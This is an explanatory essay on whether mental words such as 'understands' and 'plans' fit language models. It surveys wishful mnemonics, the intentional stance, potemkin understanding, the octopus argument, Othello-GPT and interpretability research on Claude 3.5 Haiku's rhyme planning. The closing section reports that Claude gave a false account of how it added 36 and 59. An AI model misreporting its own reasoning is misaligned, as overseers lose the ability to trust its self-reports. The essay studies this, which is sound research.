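# Saying that a language model understands, reasons or thinks: what the words get right and where they mislead

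## What people mean when they say a language model understands, reasons or thinks

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products that run on such models. The people who build, study and use them say every day that a model understands a question, knows a fact, reasons through a problem or thinks before it answers. Mostly they use these words as shorthand for patterns of behaviour that would take longer to describe. The shorthand causes trouble when someone draws a conclusion from the word that the behaviour doesn't support, and people disagree about how often that happens. Some researchers would stop using mental words for software altogether. Others find the words harmless as long as nobody bases conclusions on them, and a few hold that the words are literally true of models, or could become so.

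### What a language model does

The model processes and produces text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a single character, such as a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer text. These steps repeat several hundred times to produce a page of prose.

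In symbols, the model computes p(next token | all the tokens so far). To train it, developers feed it text that people wrote and compare its prediction at each position with the token that came next. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, slightly to lower the penalty, and the process repeats over an enormous amount of text. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. The large models of 2022 had hundreds of billions.

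*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) distinguishes what a user seems to be asking from what the model is asked. A user who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" seems to be asking about history. In an important sense, the paper argues, the model is asked which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of public text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to both questions. Likewise, the likely continuation of "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" is "the Shire". The model performs the same operation in both cases, although Armstrong's walk took place in the physical world and Frodo's return in an imaginary one.

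A model at this stage continues text, so it doesn't necessarily answer a question. In print, a question followed directly by its answer is far less common than a script with speakers' names in front of their lines, so early developers wrote prompts as scripts. Shanahan describes a hidden prefix that introduces a conversation between a human user and "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent" and gives two sample questions with their answers. The real question and the agent's name come next, which makes a reply the most likely continuation.

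Developers also train the model further, for example with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of response that human raters prefer. Shanahan illustrates this with an invented, divisive politician, Boris Frump. Before this training, the words "Boris Frump is a" might be equally likely to lead to lavish praise or a crude insult. If the raters' instructions favour neutrality, the trained model continues with something like "a well-known politician". Shanahan concludes that the result is still a model of the tokens in human language, slightly skewed. "Slightly" is less accurate now, because developers also reward models for results that a program can check, such as a correct sum or code that passes its tests. This moves the output away from what people would probably have written and towards whatever earns the reward.

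In ordinary speech, "model" can also mean either the bare model, which is the network and its parameters, or the product built around it. The product adds hidden instructions, software that manages the turns of a conversation, and often a search engine and other tools. Shanahan insists on distinguishing the two, because a statement may make sense about the product but not about the bare model.

### Wishful mnemonics

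Computer scientists were arguing about mental words for programs long before language models existed. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) scolded his AI colleagues for using what he called wishful mnemonics. A mnemonic here is a name that a programmer gives to part of a program as a reminder of what it is for. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's later explained that a wishful mnemonic names what you would like the program to do rather than what it does.

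McDermott's main example is a researcher who calls the central loop of his program UNDERSTAND. The researcher has assumed what he had to show, and he may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggests that the researcher call the loop G0034 instead and see whether he can still convince himself or anyone else that it implements some part of understanding. The computer runs the same instructions under either name, so if the program looks less impressive as G0034, the difference came from the English word.

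He applied the same test to stored facts. Programs of the time often stored knowledge in a network of labelled nodes, where a link might record that HAPPINESS is a STATE-OF-MIND. The essay *Truly Part of You* quotes his suggestion to rename STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, after which the entry "looks much more dubious". The node contained only its label, and the reader had supplied the rest of its meaning.

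A language model's parameters are unlabelled numbers, so the mental words come from the people who describe it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) finds wishful mnemonics in such descriptions, meaning terms that credit a program with abilities people only hope it has. For example, IBM's website claimed that Watson "understands context and nuance in seven languages". Researchers do something similar when they name a test after the skill they hope it measures. Readers then take a high score on a test of "understanding" as a sign of understanding, whatever the questions were.

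The habit is common in technical writing too. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) reports that 81 of the first 100 abstracts from that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a major conference on language technology, dealt with language models. Of those 81, 32 used anthropomorphic terms such as "considers" or "knows" to describe a model. The number depends on what one counts as anthropomorphic, and it doesn't show whether any specialist was misled. The paper attributes the habit to anthropomorphic terms being easier to use, though less precise.

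Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, repeat McDermott's passage and want to go much further. They object to "reasoning" and "chain of thought", and also to "ignore", because it implies that the system could have paid attention. They also object to saying that you "asked" a system and it "told" you, because both verbs imply an intention to communicate. They worry that such words oversell the product and hide the people responsible for its output, and they want writers to describe what people use a system to do.

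In his 1976 warning, McDermott held the programmer guilty "until proven innocent", so a program could in principle deserve the name UNDERSTAND. Bender and Inie, by contrast, write that even flawless execution of a task people associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent, so on their view no test score could justify the word. Someone who thinks understanding is just a sufficiently broad and reliable ability will disagree with them whatever the test results.

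### The intentional stance

The best-known defence of mental words for machines is also older than the warning. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers how a person playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. She could take what he calls the physical stance and use the laws of nature to trace the electrical events through the machine, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. She could instead take the design stance and follow the program's instructions, assuming that the machine works as its designers intended. People take this stance when they predict that a typewriter's bell will ring near the margin. But the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

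The player's remaining option is to work out the best move, given the rules and goals of chess and the information the machine has, and expect the machine to make it. This is the intentional stance. The player treats the machine's information as its beliefs and its goals as its desires, and asks what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. A player who leaves her queen undefended can expect the machine to take it, even if she has never seen its code.

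Dennett calls it misplaced to doubt that the chess computer really has beliefs. His definition requires only that we can explain and predict the system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it, and the predictions are the same whether we speak of "beliefs" or of an "information-store". The choice of stance is practical, so the same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when improving it and the physical stance when repairing it. Dennett described the computer's rationality as "pinched and artificial" and did not claim that the machine had a mind like ours.

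But the stance commits you to more than the beliefs you ascribe, and this matters a lot for language models. Dennett points out that ascribing beliefs to something predicts nothing unless you suppose that it also believes what follows from them, because otherwise it might do something utterly stupid at any moment. So ascribing a belief means making a set of predictions, which can turn out to be wrong.

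People are slow to notice when an assumption of rationality fails. Dennett observes that when an acquaintance acts oddly, we first suppose that she hadn't heard or that she wanted something else, and we stop treating her as rational only in extreme cases. Someone who brings that habit to a language model can explain away many bad answers.

### When the shorthand stops being harmless

Shanahan accepts the intentional stance for everyday machines. People say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, or that the mail server won't talk to the network. This does no harm, because everyone knows it is a turn of phrase. He doesn't object to describing language models this way, as long as people know that this is a turn of phrase too.

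He worries that language models strain the condition. He cites the finding that a model does better on reasoning tasks when the prompt tells it to "think step by step". The old sign that speakers didn't mean such words literally was that they never acted on them. Nobody seriously told a mail server to try harder, for example. But people do act on the words with a language model, and in 2022 telling one to think step by step was sound advice.

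Shanahan illustrates what goes missing with a story in which Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies to the south of Rwanda. "I think it's Burundi", Bob replies. Bob is often wrong about such things, so Alice also asks BOT, a simple question-answering system that contains a language model, and it also answers Burundi. Alice might reasonably say that both Bob and BOT knew.

Applied to Bob, the word implies a lot. He understands that the question comes from a person and that his answer will affect what she believes. He knows what she is likely to know already, and he intends to tell her something. He can also check whether he is right by looking at a map, asking someone better informed or arguing the matter out.

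Shanahan considers the bare model in BOT separately from the whole system, which combines the model with other software. The bare model only predicts sequences. One might say that it knows which words tend to follow which, but knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He illustrates the difference with a nursery rhyme: "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but nobody can know *that twinkle twinkle little*, because there is no such fact. He thinks the whole system is at least the kind of thing that could have beliefs, but that BOT has none because it can't check its words against the world or revise them when the evidence changes.

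The nursery rhyme shows that the two kinds of knowledge are different, but a network that has become very good at the first may still have picked up some of the second. Shanahan considers this possibility and answers that the model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth. That is a strong claim about mechanisms that researchers had barely begun to examine in 2022.

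He accepts that a model "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, and treats "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" as a figure of speech. The comparison seems to understate what the model does. Dennett had imagined a man who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English, and so possesses its information only in a feeble sense. The chess computer possesses its information in a stronger sense, because it uses it to choose a move. Unlike an encyclopedia, a language model also applies what it stores to questions that nobody has written down before.

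Some of the premises about BOT no longer describe the products that most people use. BOT consists of a model, a prefix and some software for taking turns, and it can't consult anything outside itself. Current assistants have some access to evidence, because they can search the web, open a map, run a calculation or read a photograph, and they can use the results to correct an earlier answer. Shanahan anticipated this when he discussed early systems that looked things up, and he granted that the intentional stance becomes more compelling for a whole system of that kind.

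Two of his points still hold after the change. The first is that the model inside the product still produces its output token by token. If a user switches off the search tool, she is left with something closer to BOT, though she will probably still say that "it knows". The second is that Alice checks facts as a language-using animal who shares a world with other people, which no current product is. That is true, but it is hard to say what a product would get wrong because of it.

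The argument about BOT also applies only to knowledge and belief, and Shanahan finds the question of reasoning harder to settle. Whether an inference is valid doesn't depend on what its words refer to. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and a system can work this out without access to any squirgles. His reservation about "reasoning" concerns trust. A theorem prover follows the rules of logic because its programmers built it to, whereas a language model completes a pattern, which often produces a valid argument but doesn't guarantee one. He leaves aside the separate argument that text alone cannot give a model the meanings of words.

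None of this is meant to rule out these words permanently. When Shanahan asks whether a system "really" believes something, he is asking whether we would still want to say "believes" once we knew more about how the system works.

### Three readings of one sentence

Someone who says "the model understands tenancy law" may be using a figure of speech, like saying that the car doesn't like the cold, and would use a plainer word if asked. He may instead be claiming that the model has an ability, namely that it will correctly answer questions on tenancy law, including new ones. A test can show this claim to be false. Or he may mean that the model has the state that a lawyer has when she understands tenancy law, whatever that state turns out to involve.

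People often move from the claim about ability to the claim about a human state without noticing, as in "The model understands tenancy law, so it will tell me if I've left out something important." The evidence for the first half of that sentence might be a good score on a law exam, but the second half relies on something the exam never tested. The inference is fair for a human lawyer, because the understanding that got her through the exam also makes her ask about a missing deposit receipt. For the model, someone would have to show that passing the exam and asking about missing information go together. The model may well ask about the receipt, but its exam score isn't much of a reason to expect it to.

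*LLMorphism* (2026), which is mostly about the reverse mistake of thinking that people work like language models, identifies the same doubtful step. Observing that a model's output resembles human language is fair, but treating that resemblance as evidence of similar cognition is much less safe. People do so naturally because language is one of the main ways we see each other's thinking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls the effect linguistic pareidolia, after the tendency to see faces in clouds, and suggests that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to prevent it. The paper adds that some psychological descriptions of these systems may still be correct, so each capacity needs its own evidence.

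Not everyone accepts that ability and human state are separate claims. The forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes a later statement by Dennett that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but one that only the success of the predictive strategy can confirm. If that is right, a model would have beliefs if all the predictions came true, with no further test to pass, and the words could be literally true of it. This standard is demanding because the predictions have to cover everything that follows from the belief, not just the model's answers to test questions.

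The two sides can disagree about what understanding is and still want to look at the same evidence. For any sentence that applies a mental word to a model, we can ask what the word leads readers to expect, what anyone has measured, and which expectations held. Someone who reads "BOT knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda" would expect BOT to give the same answer tomorrow, and when the question is worded differently. They would also expect BOT to name Rwanda among the countries that border Burundi, and not to switch to Uganda because a user insists on it. Alice has measured one reply to one question, and it was correct. She hasn't tested the other expectations, but she could check most of them in a few minutes.

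## Models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it

If a person can explain what a haiku is, we expect her to recognise one and to write one, even if it isn't very good. People expect the same of a language model when they say it understands haikus. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested this expectation on seven models. The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often misapplied the concepts they had just defined.

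In one example, GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, clearly and correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether its own text rhymed, it answered that it didn't. A person who misunderstood the scheme would have failed at the explanation, and a person who couldn't hear rhymes would have failed at judging the result too. It is hard to think of a misunderstanding that would make someone fail only at the writing.

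### Why an exam is a fair test of people

An exam contains a tiny fraction of the possible questions about its subject. We still trust it because people misunderstand things in a limited number of regular ways. Someone who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal the mistake. If a model can misunderstand haikus in ways that no person does, those questions may not reveal its mistake, and passing the exam is weaker evidence that it understands haikus.

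Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of it. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1}, which marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone is a minimal set S of strings from X such that if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*. So a person who judges every string in the keystone correctly can't hold any of the human misconceptions.

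For example, suppose people get haikus wrong in only two ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5 syllables, and others think any three lines will do. If we ask everyone whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku, both mistaken groups will say yes and only the people who know the real rule will say no, so this single question is a keystone. Now suppose a model rejects the 5-8-5 poem but accepts a poem with four syllables in each line. Nobody in this population would give both answers. The model has passed a test that works perfectly on these people, even though it hasn't learned the rule.

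The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that were all façade. Formally, f(x) = f*(x) for every x in a keystone, but f ≠ f*. Any string on which the two disagree is a potemkin, like the four-syllable poem. So a keystone is a valid test of models if models can hold exactly the interpretations that people can. (It would actually be enough that models have no misconceptions that people lack.)

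A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source, so exam scores are still meaningful. But using the score to predict anything else is unreliable, as with the tenancy law exam.

### What the models were asked to do

The researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They asked each model to define every concept, graded the 224 definitions themselves, and treated a correct definition as the keystone. They then set three kinds of task that required the model to use the concept.

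In the classification task, the model labeled each example as a true instance of the concept or not. The researchers wrote some of the literary examples themselves, and the rest were poems from recent competitions, too new to be in the models' training text. Doctoral students in economics wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists judged whether the writer of each post showed a given bias.

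In the generation task, the model wrote an instance of the concept under extra conditions, such as an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and the word "gravity", or a game with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the editing task, the model changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section.

The table shows each model's potemkin rate, which is based on the share of wrong answers about concepts the model had defined correctly.

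| Model | Classification (1 = guessing) | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| All seven | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The researchers doubled the error rate in the first column so that guessing, which gets half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, would score 1. An overall rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. The other two columns are plain error rates, so the models failed about 40% of the generation and editing tasks.

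The averages also combine subjects with very different failure rates. When asked to construct games, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed for every concept they had defined correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed for 22%. On the psychological biases, Claude made no mistakes in generation or editing. But each model wrote only one answer per concept in the generation task, so one answer changes the rate for the nine game theory concepts by about eleven percentage points.

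### How much the scores can show

The scores show that a correct definition from these models was weak evidence that they could apply the concept reliably. The paper also makes a larger claim, that the models fail in ways no person would. That claim needs a comparison with people, but the researchers don't report people's scores on the same tasks. They answer the objection that the tasks were too hard with selected mistakes that they judge nobody who understood the concept would make.

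This is convincing for the rhyme scheme but less so for game theory, where the model might have to fill a three-by-three table of payoffs so that exactly four outcomes are Pareto optimal. A student who understood the idea well would still want paper and several attempts. The Reddit posts raise another problem, because whether a stranger's complaint shows "naive cynicism" is a matter of judgement. If two psychologists say it does and one says it doesn't, a model that gives the minority answer is marked wrong.

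The formal definition also leaves no room for slips, because it treats a person's understanding as a fixed function that, once correct, gives the right answer to every question. Real people know a rule and still break it when they are tired or have to follow four other rules at once. The paper's claim that people "by construction" cannot show potemkin understanding is true of people as it defines them, but whether it is true of students is an empirical question.

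Another possible objection is that a correct definition alone is too weak a test of understanding. Teachers don't credit a pupil with understanding the quadratic formula until she has used it a few times. The researchers therefore ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly before it was scored on ten further questions. The stricter entry test improved the results only modestly, so the problem isn't just that definitions are easy to recite.

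They next tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept, or no consistent idea. They had nine models write five true and five false examples of every concept, then asked each model, in separate conversations, whether each example it had written was a true one. They scored the answers on the same doubled scale, where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than guessing. Scores ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, which means GPT-4o's answers contradicted its own examples about a third of the time.

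The paper concludes that the failures stem from incoherence. That fits GPT-4o but not DeepSeek-R1, which judged its own examples consistently nearly every time, scoring only 0.04 for incoherence, and still failed about half of its editing tasks. Asking a model to check its own work can therefore catch GPT-4o's kind of mistake, but it will do little about a mistake that the model makes consistently.

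The last experiment needed no human graders. The researchers took questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, and kept those that a model answered correctly. For each one, the model wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers, some of which had a deliberate error added. The researchers counted each unexpected grade as a potemkin. The average rate was 0.62, again doubled, so about 31% of the grades were unexpected.

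In one example, Claude correctly stated that two people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one guest at a family reunion tells another, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." It answered that the two guests were third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. The answer was right, because the brothers' children are first cousins, the brothers' grandchildren are second cousins, and the guests are the brothers' great-grandchildren.

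The researchers count such a case deliberately, since a grader who understood cousins would have recognised the correct answer. That seems fair, but people make this mistake too, including people who can define "second cousin". The 31% therefore measures how often the models misapplied something after getting a related exam question right. It doesn't measure how many of those mistakes people wouldn't make. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates shouldn't be quoted for a current assistant.

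### The octopus, and two replies

The evidence so far has been about behaviour. Some researchers think that no behaviour, however good, can settle whether a language model understands, because a system that learns only from text has nothing to connect its words to. This goes against a very old habit of judging thought by the use of language. Freire and colleagues recount that Descartes took the apt use of words, in endlessly varied circumstances, to be the only reliable outward sign of thought.

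*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes its case with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in place of the other.

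The octopus can reply convincingly as long as the conversation is small talk. Then a bear attacks the islander, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't give a useful reply. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between the form of an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which is something outside language. The octopus has only had the forms. They conclude that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, however much text it is given.

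The story's prediction about behaviour has fared badly, because a current assistant gives sensible advice about bears and sticks. The octopus had only two people's chat to learn from, while a language model trains on text by millions of people, many of whom have described bears at length. The assistant's success does not count against the story's separate claim about meaning, since on Bender and Koller's definition a system that has only learned forms can still give a useful reply. In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Michael and colleagues asked language-technology researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 51% agreed that it could.

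Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition. They argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its conceptual role, which is how it relates to other concepts and what one can infer from it. For example, we can't point at a Nash equilibrium. We understand the term if we know that no player in one can gain by changing strategy alone, and can use that fact. Text contains many such relations, so a model could in principle learn them from it.

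This reply favors language models in principle, but it makes the potemkin results a bigger problem for them. If the meaning of "slant rhyme" is the role the term plays in everything one does with it, then a model that defines it correctly but misuses it has learned only part of that role. The octopus argument, by contrast, would be just as strong if every model had scored perfectly.

Another reply comes from looking inside a model. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The lists contained only the names of squares in the order of play, with no board or rules. The model learned to continue a game with legal moves almost every time.

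The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the state of the board from the activity inside Othello-GPT. The probe was accurate, and far more so than a similar probe on an untrained model. That alone doesn't show that the model used the information, so they altered the internal activity until the probe read a disc as the opposite colour. The model's next moves changed to ones legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that couldn't arise in a legal game, which the model can't have memorised.

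A model trained only on sequences can therefore build an internal representation of what the sequences are about, and use it. This is evidence against the claim that next-token prediction can only pick up which words go together. But the result supports less than people sometimes take it to. An Othello board has 64 squares, and the moves determine its state completely, whereas text gives a partial and often false account of the world. A representation that a probe can decode may also play no part in the output, so the alteration was needed to show that the model used it. A representation that the model uses in one task may still go unused in another. GPT-4o, for example, evidently had the information about its failed rhyme, because it answered correctly when asked.

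### Stochastic parrots and invented languages

"Stochastic parrot", the best-known name for the sceptical view, comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and others. The paper describes a language model as a system that strings words together according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part. Many people now apply the term "stochastic parrot" to any language model, including ones quite unlike those of 2021.

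Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested what they call the strong version of the stochastic parrot idea, which holds that surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to appear near each other, can ultimately explain everything a model does. They described invented languages in plain English and asked models to write in or translate into them. They chose the rules so that following familiar patterns would produce wrong answers.

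The researchers ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3. They tested Qwen3 with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it writes a chain of thought before answering. Llama 3 was a base model, without the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for pieces of their prompts and answers, and found only a few chance matches with a paraphrase of one rule, in pages about embroidery files and email links.

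The simplest task gave the model a list of letter pairs that are very rare in English, such as QJ and VX. In one version, the model had to write a story in an invented language built from these pairs. In another, it had to write the story in English. If models merely echoed the prompt, the rare pairs should have been about as common in both stories. After the researchers removed text outside the story, rare pairs made up 57% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical story in the invented language and 0.2% in its typical English story. OLMo 2 and Qwen3 with thinking showed similar gaps. Llama 3 hardly used the pairs in either version.

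A second task asked for English with an extra, irrelevant verb in every clause and the ending -qw on that verb. When the instructions added that the extra verb should feel random, all five set-ups chose verbs less related in meaning to their neighbours. But they didn't always follow the other instructions. GPT-4o wrote "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly", where the extra verb, "sleep", is suitably random but the marker is on "loved".

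Translation was the hardest kind of task. In one task, models translated two sentences about Mary and her mother between two invented languages. The ending -qw marks the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second, so a model that copied it would move the event into the future. All the models came closer to the right answer than random strings of letters did, but even copying the source text would do that, because the source and the answer share Mary's name and the verb stems.

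A stricter task removed this advantage by requiring an answer in digits and punctuation, while the prompt spelled out the numbers as words. "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes 354075608095!-, where 0 stands for a space. The first word, 354, combines a pronoun (3), female gender (5) and possession (4). The next words are 756 for "mother's", 8 for "cat" and 95! for "was happy", which combines the verb "to be", the past tense and a positive feeling. The dash ends the sentence.

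The researchers scored each answer by its similarity to the correct string, from 0 to 1. Qwen3 with thinking had a median of 0.65 and was occasionally exactly right. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 had medians of 0. Yet OLMo 2 had scored 85.6% on a standard test of following instructions. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that a high benchmark score may not measure the ability the benchmark is named after, which is close to the conclusion of the potemkin study.

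The exact answers are very hard to explain by surface patterns, and one good case is enough to refute the claim that surface patterns explain everything, though few people may hold the claim in that form. The researchers concede that if "pattern" covers patterns at any level of abstraction, then everything the models did was pattern matching too. They describe their result as an existence proof that a model can sometimes act on the content of an instruction, and explicitly don't claim human-like understanding or reasoning. Their preprint is the first of two parts, tests only five set-ups, and leaves most of the analysis of failures for later. It also doesn't answer the octopus argument, which concerns the link between words and the world, because an invented language made of digits can't test that link.

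### What "understands" lets a reader expect

A reader who hears that a model understands a concept can expect the model to explain it well and to answer more questions like the ones it has already got right. She can also expect it to apply the concept to new cases better than chance, including cases no one has written about. Hearing the model called a "stochastic parrot" would lead her to underestimate how well it handles those new cases.

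A user can't assume that a model will follow a rule it has just explained, or that it will later judge its own answer correct. Each of these needs its own test, and the test should resemble the work. Someone who wants help with slant rhyme could ask the model which of ten word pairs are slant rhymes and check its answers. Asking for a definition would reveal very little, because the seven models nearly always gave a correct one, even for concepts they then misapplied.

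## Claude 3.5 Haiku's planning and its account of its own addition

A poet writing a rhyming couplet can choose the last word first and write towards it, or she can start the line without a plan and look for a rhyme when she gets to the end. The couplet may look the same either way, so reading it won't tell us whether she planned. To find out whether a language model plans, researchers can change its internal activity while it writes, as they did with the Othello model.

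In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They found good evidence that the model planned some of its rhymes. They also found that it gave a false account of how it had added two numbers.

### Features, graphs and interventions

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, each containing many simple units called neurons, which can be more or less active. Most neurons have many unrelated roles rather than standing for a single concept, such as rabbits or Texas, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

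The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the neurons' output using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, calls this imitation a replacement model. A feature is a pattern of activity that often matches something a person can name. The researchers label a feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it. If nearly all the passages mention rabbits, they call it a "rabbit" feature.

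For a given prompt, they then draw an attribution graph. Each node is an active feature, and each arrow shows how strongly one feature raises or lowers another. They remove the weak arrows and group similar features by hand, which leaves a diagram of the main steps from prompt to answer.

Claude completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the sentence or worked out that the state was Texas. In the graph, the Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". A shortcut operated alongside these two steps, so the model relied partly on memory and partly on working out the state.

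The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it by suppressing or adding groups of features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

McDermott's complaint about UNDERSTAND could apply here too, because people chose the labels and might have seen what they hoped to see. The intervention is a good answer to him, because swapping the Texas features for the California features still changes "Austin" to "Sacramento" if we rename the Texas features G1073. The researchers also settled their labels before measuring the effects.

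### Planning a rhyme

The researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan. They expected it to write word by word until the end of the line, then pick a word that rhymed and made sense.

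The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for that rhyme, which had then activated the features for the two words.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Claude write a line that ended in "habit". Adding a "green" feature from another poem made it write one that ended in "green". The same change at any other token had no effect on the last word, which is consistent with Claude choosing that word before it began the line.

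The candidate word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like" in the middle of the line. With "rabbit" suppressed, Claude wrote a different lead-in that suited "habit". The word "plans" fits this part of the result best, because the model was preparing for a word several tokens away.

The researchers also added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, it originally wrote about "the peaceful night", but with "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In another poem, with "rabbit" added, it ended the line with a similar animal, "a timid hare", instead of the word "rabbit".

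### Why the intervention is better evidence than the poem

A model that improvised well would also write good couplets, so a good couplet gives little reason to prefer planning over improvisation as the explanation. The intervention can distinguish the two, because if Claude chose its rhyme only at the end of the line, changing a feature at the line break shouldn't alter the middle. When the researchers changed only that feature, the middle of the line changed. As with Othello-GPT, this also showed that the model used what it represented.

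Claude can plan a rhyme even though it outputs only a prediction of the next token, because its internal computation can also prepare for later tokens. Training penalises the model for poor predictions at every position, so it helps to work out something early that will be useful for a later token.

"Plans" can lead a reader to expect much more than this. A person who plans a line usually notices if her chosen word no longer fits. When the researchers forced on the feature for "green" after a line ending in "light", Claude wrote towards "green" even though the two words don't rhyme. This isn't a fair test of whether Claude can revise a plan, because the researchers imposed the word, but they also didn't show that it can. The experiments concern only the last word of the next line, and they give no reason to think that Claude had a plan for a whole poem or a longer task.

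The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't determine whether Claude doesn't always plan or the replacement model lacks features for some of the planned words. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the successes as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in certain cases but not how common it is.

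Even the successful graphs leave out a lot. They include error terms for what the replacement model fails to reproduce, which nobody can interpret. They also copy Claude's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, without explaining them. Some interventions needed unnaturally strong changes, such as six times a feature's usual activity in an experiment on antonyms, and a model changed that much may not behave normally. Anthropic also says that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human work.

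### Adding 36 and 59

Most people learn at school to add numbers like 36 and 59 by starting with the ones. 6 + 9 = 15, so we write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which gives 95.

Claude got the same answer without carrying anything. One set of features added a number near 36 to a number near 60 and produced a sum near 92. Another set used only the last digits, 6 and 9, which meant the sum had to end in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

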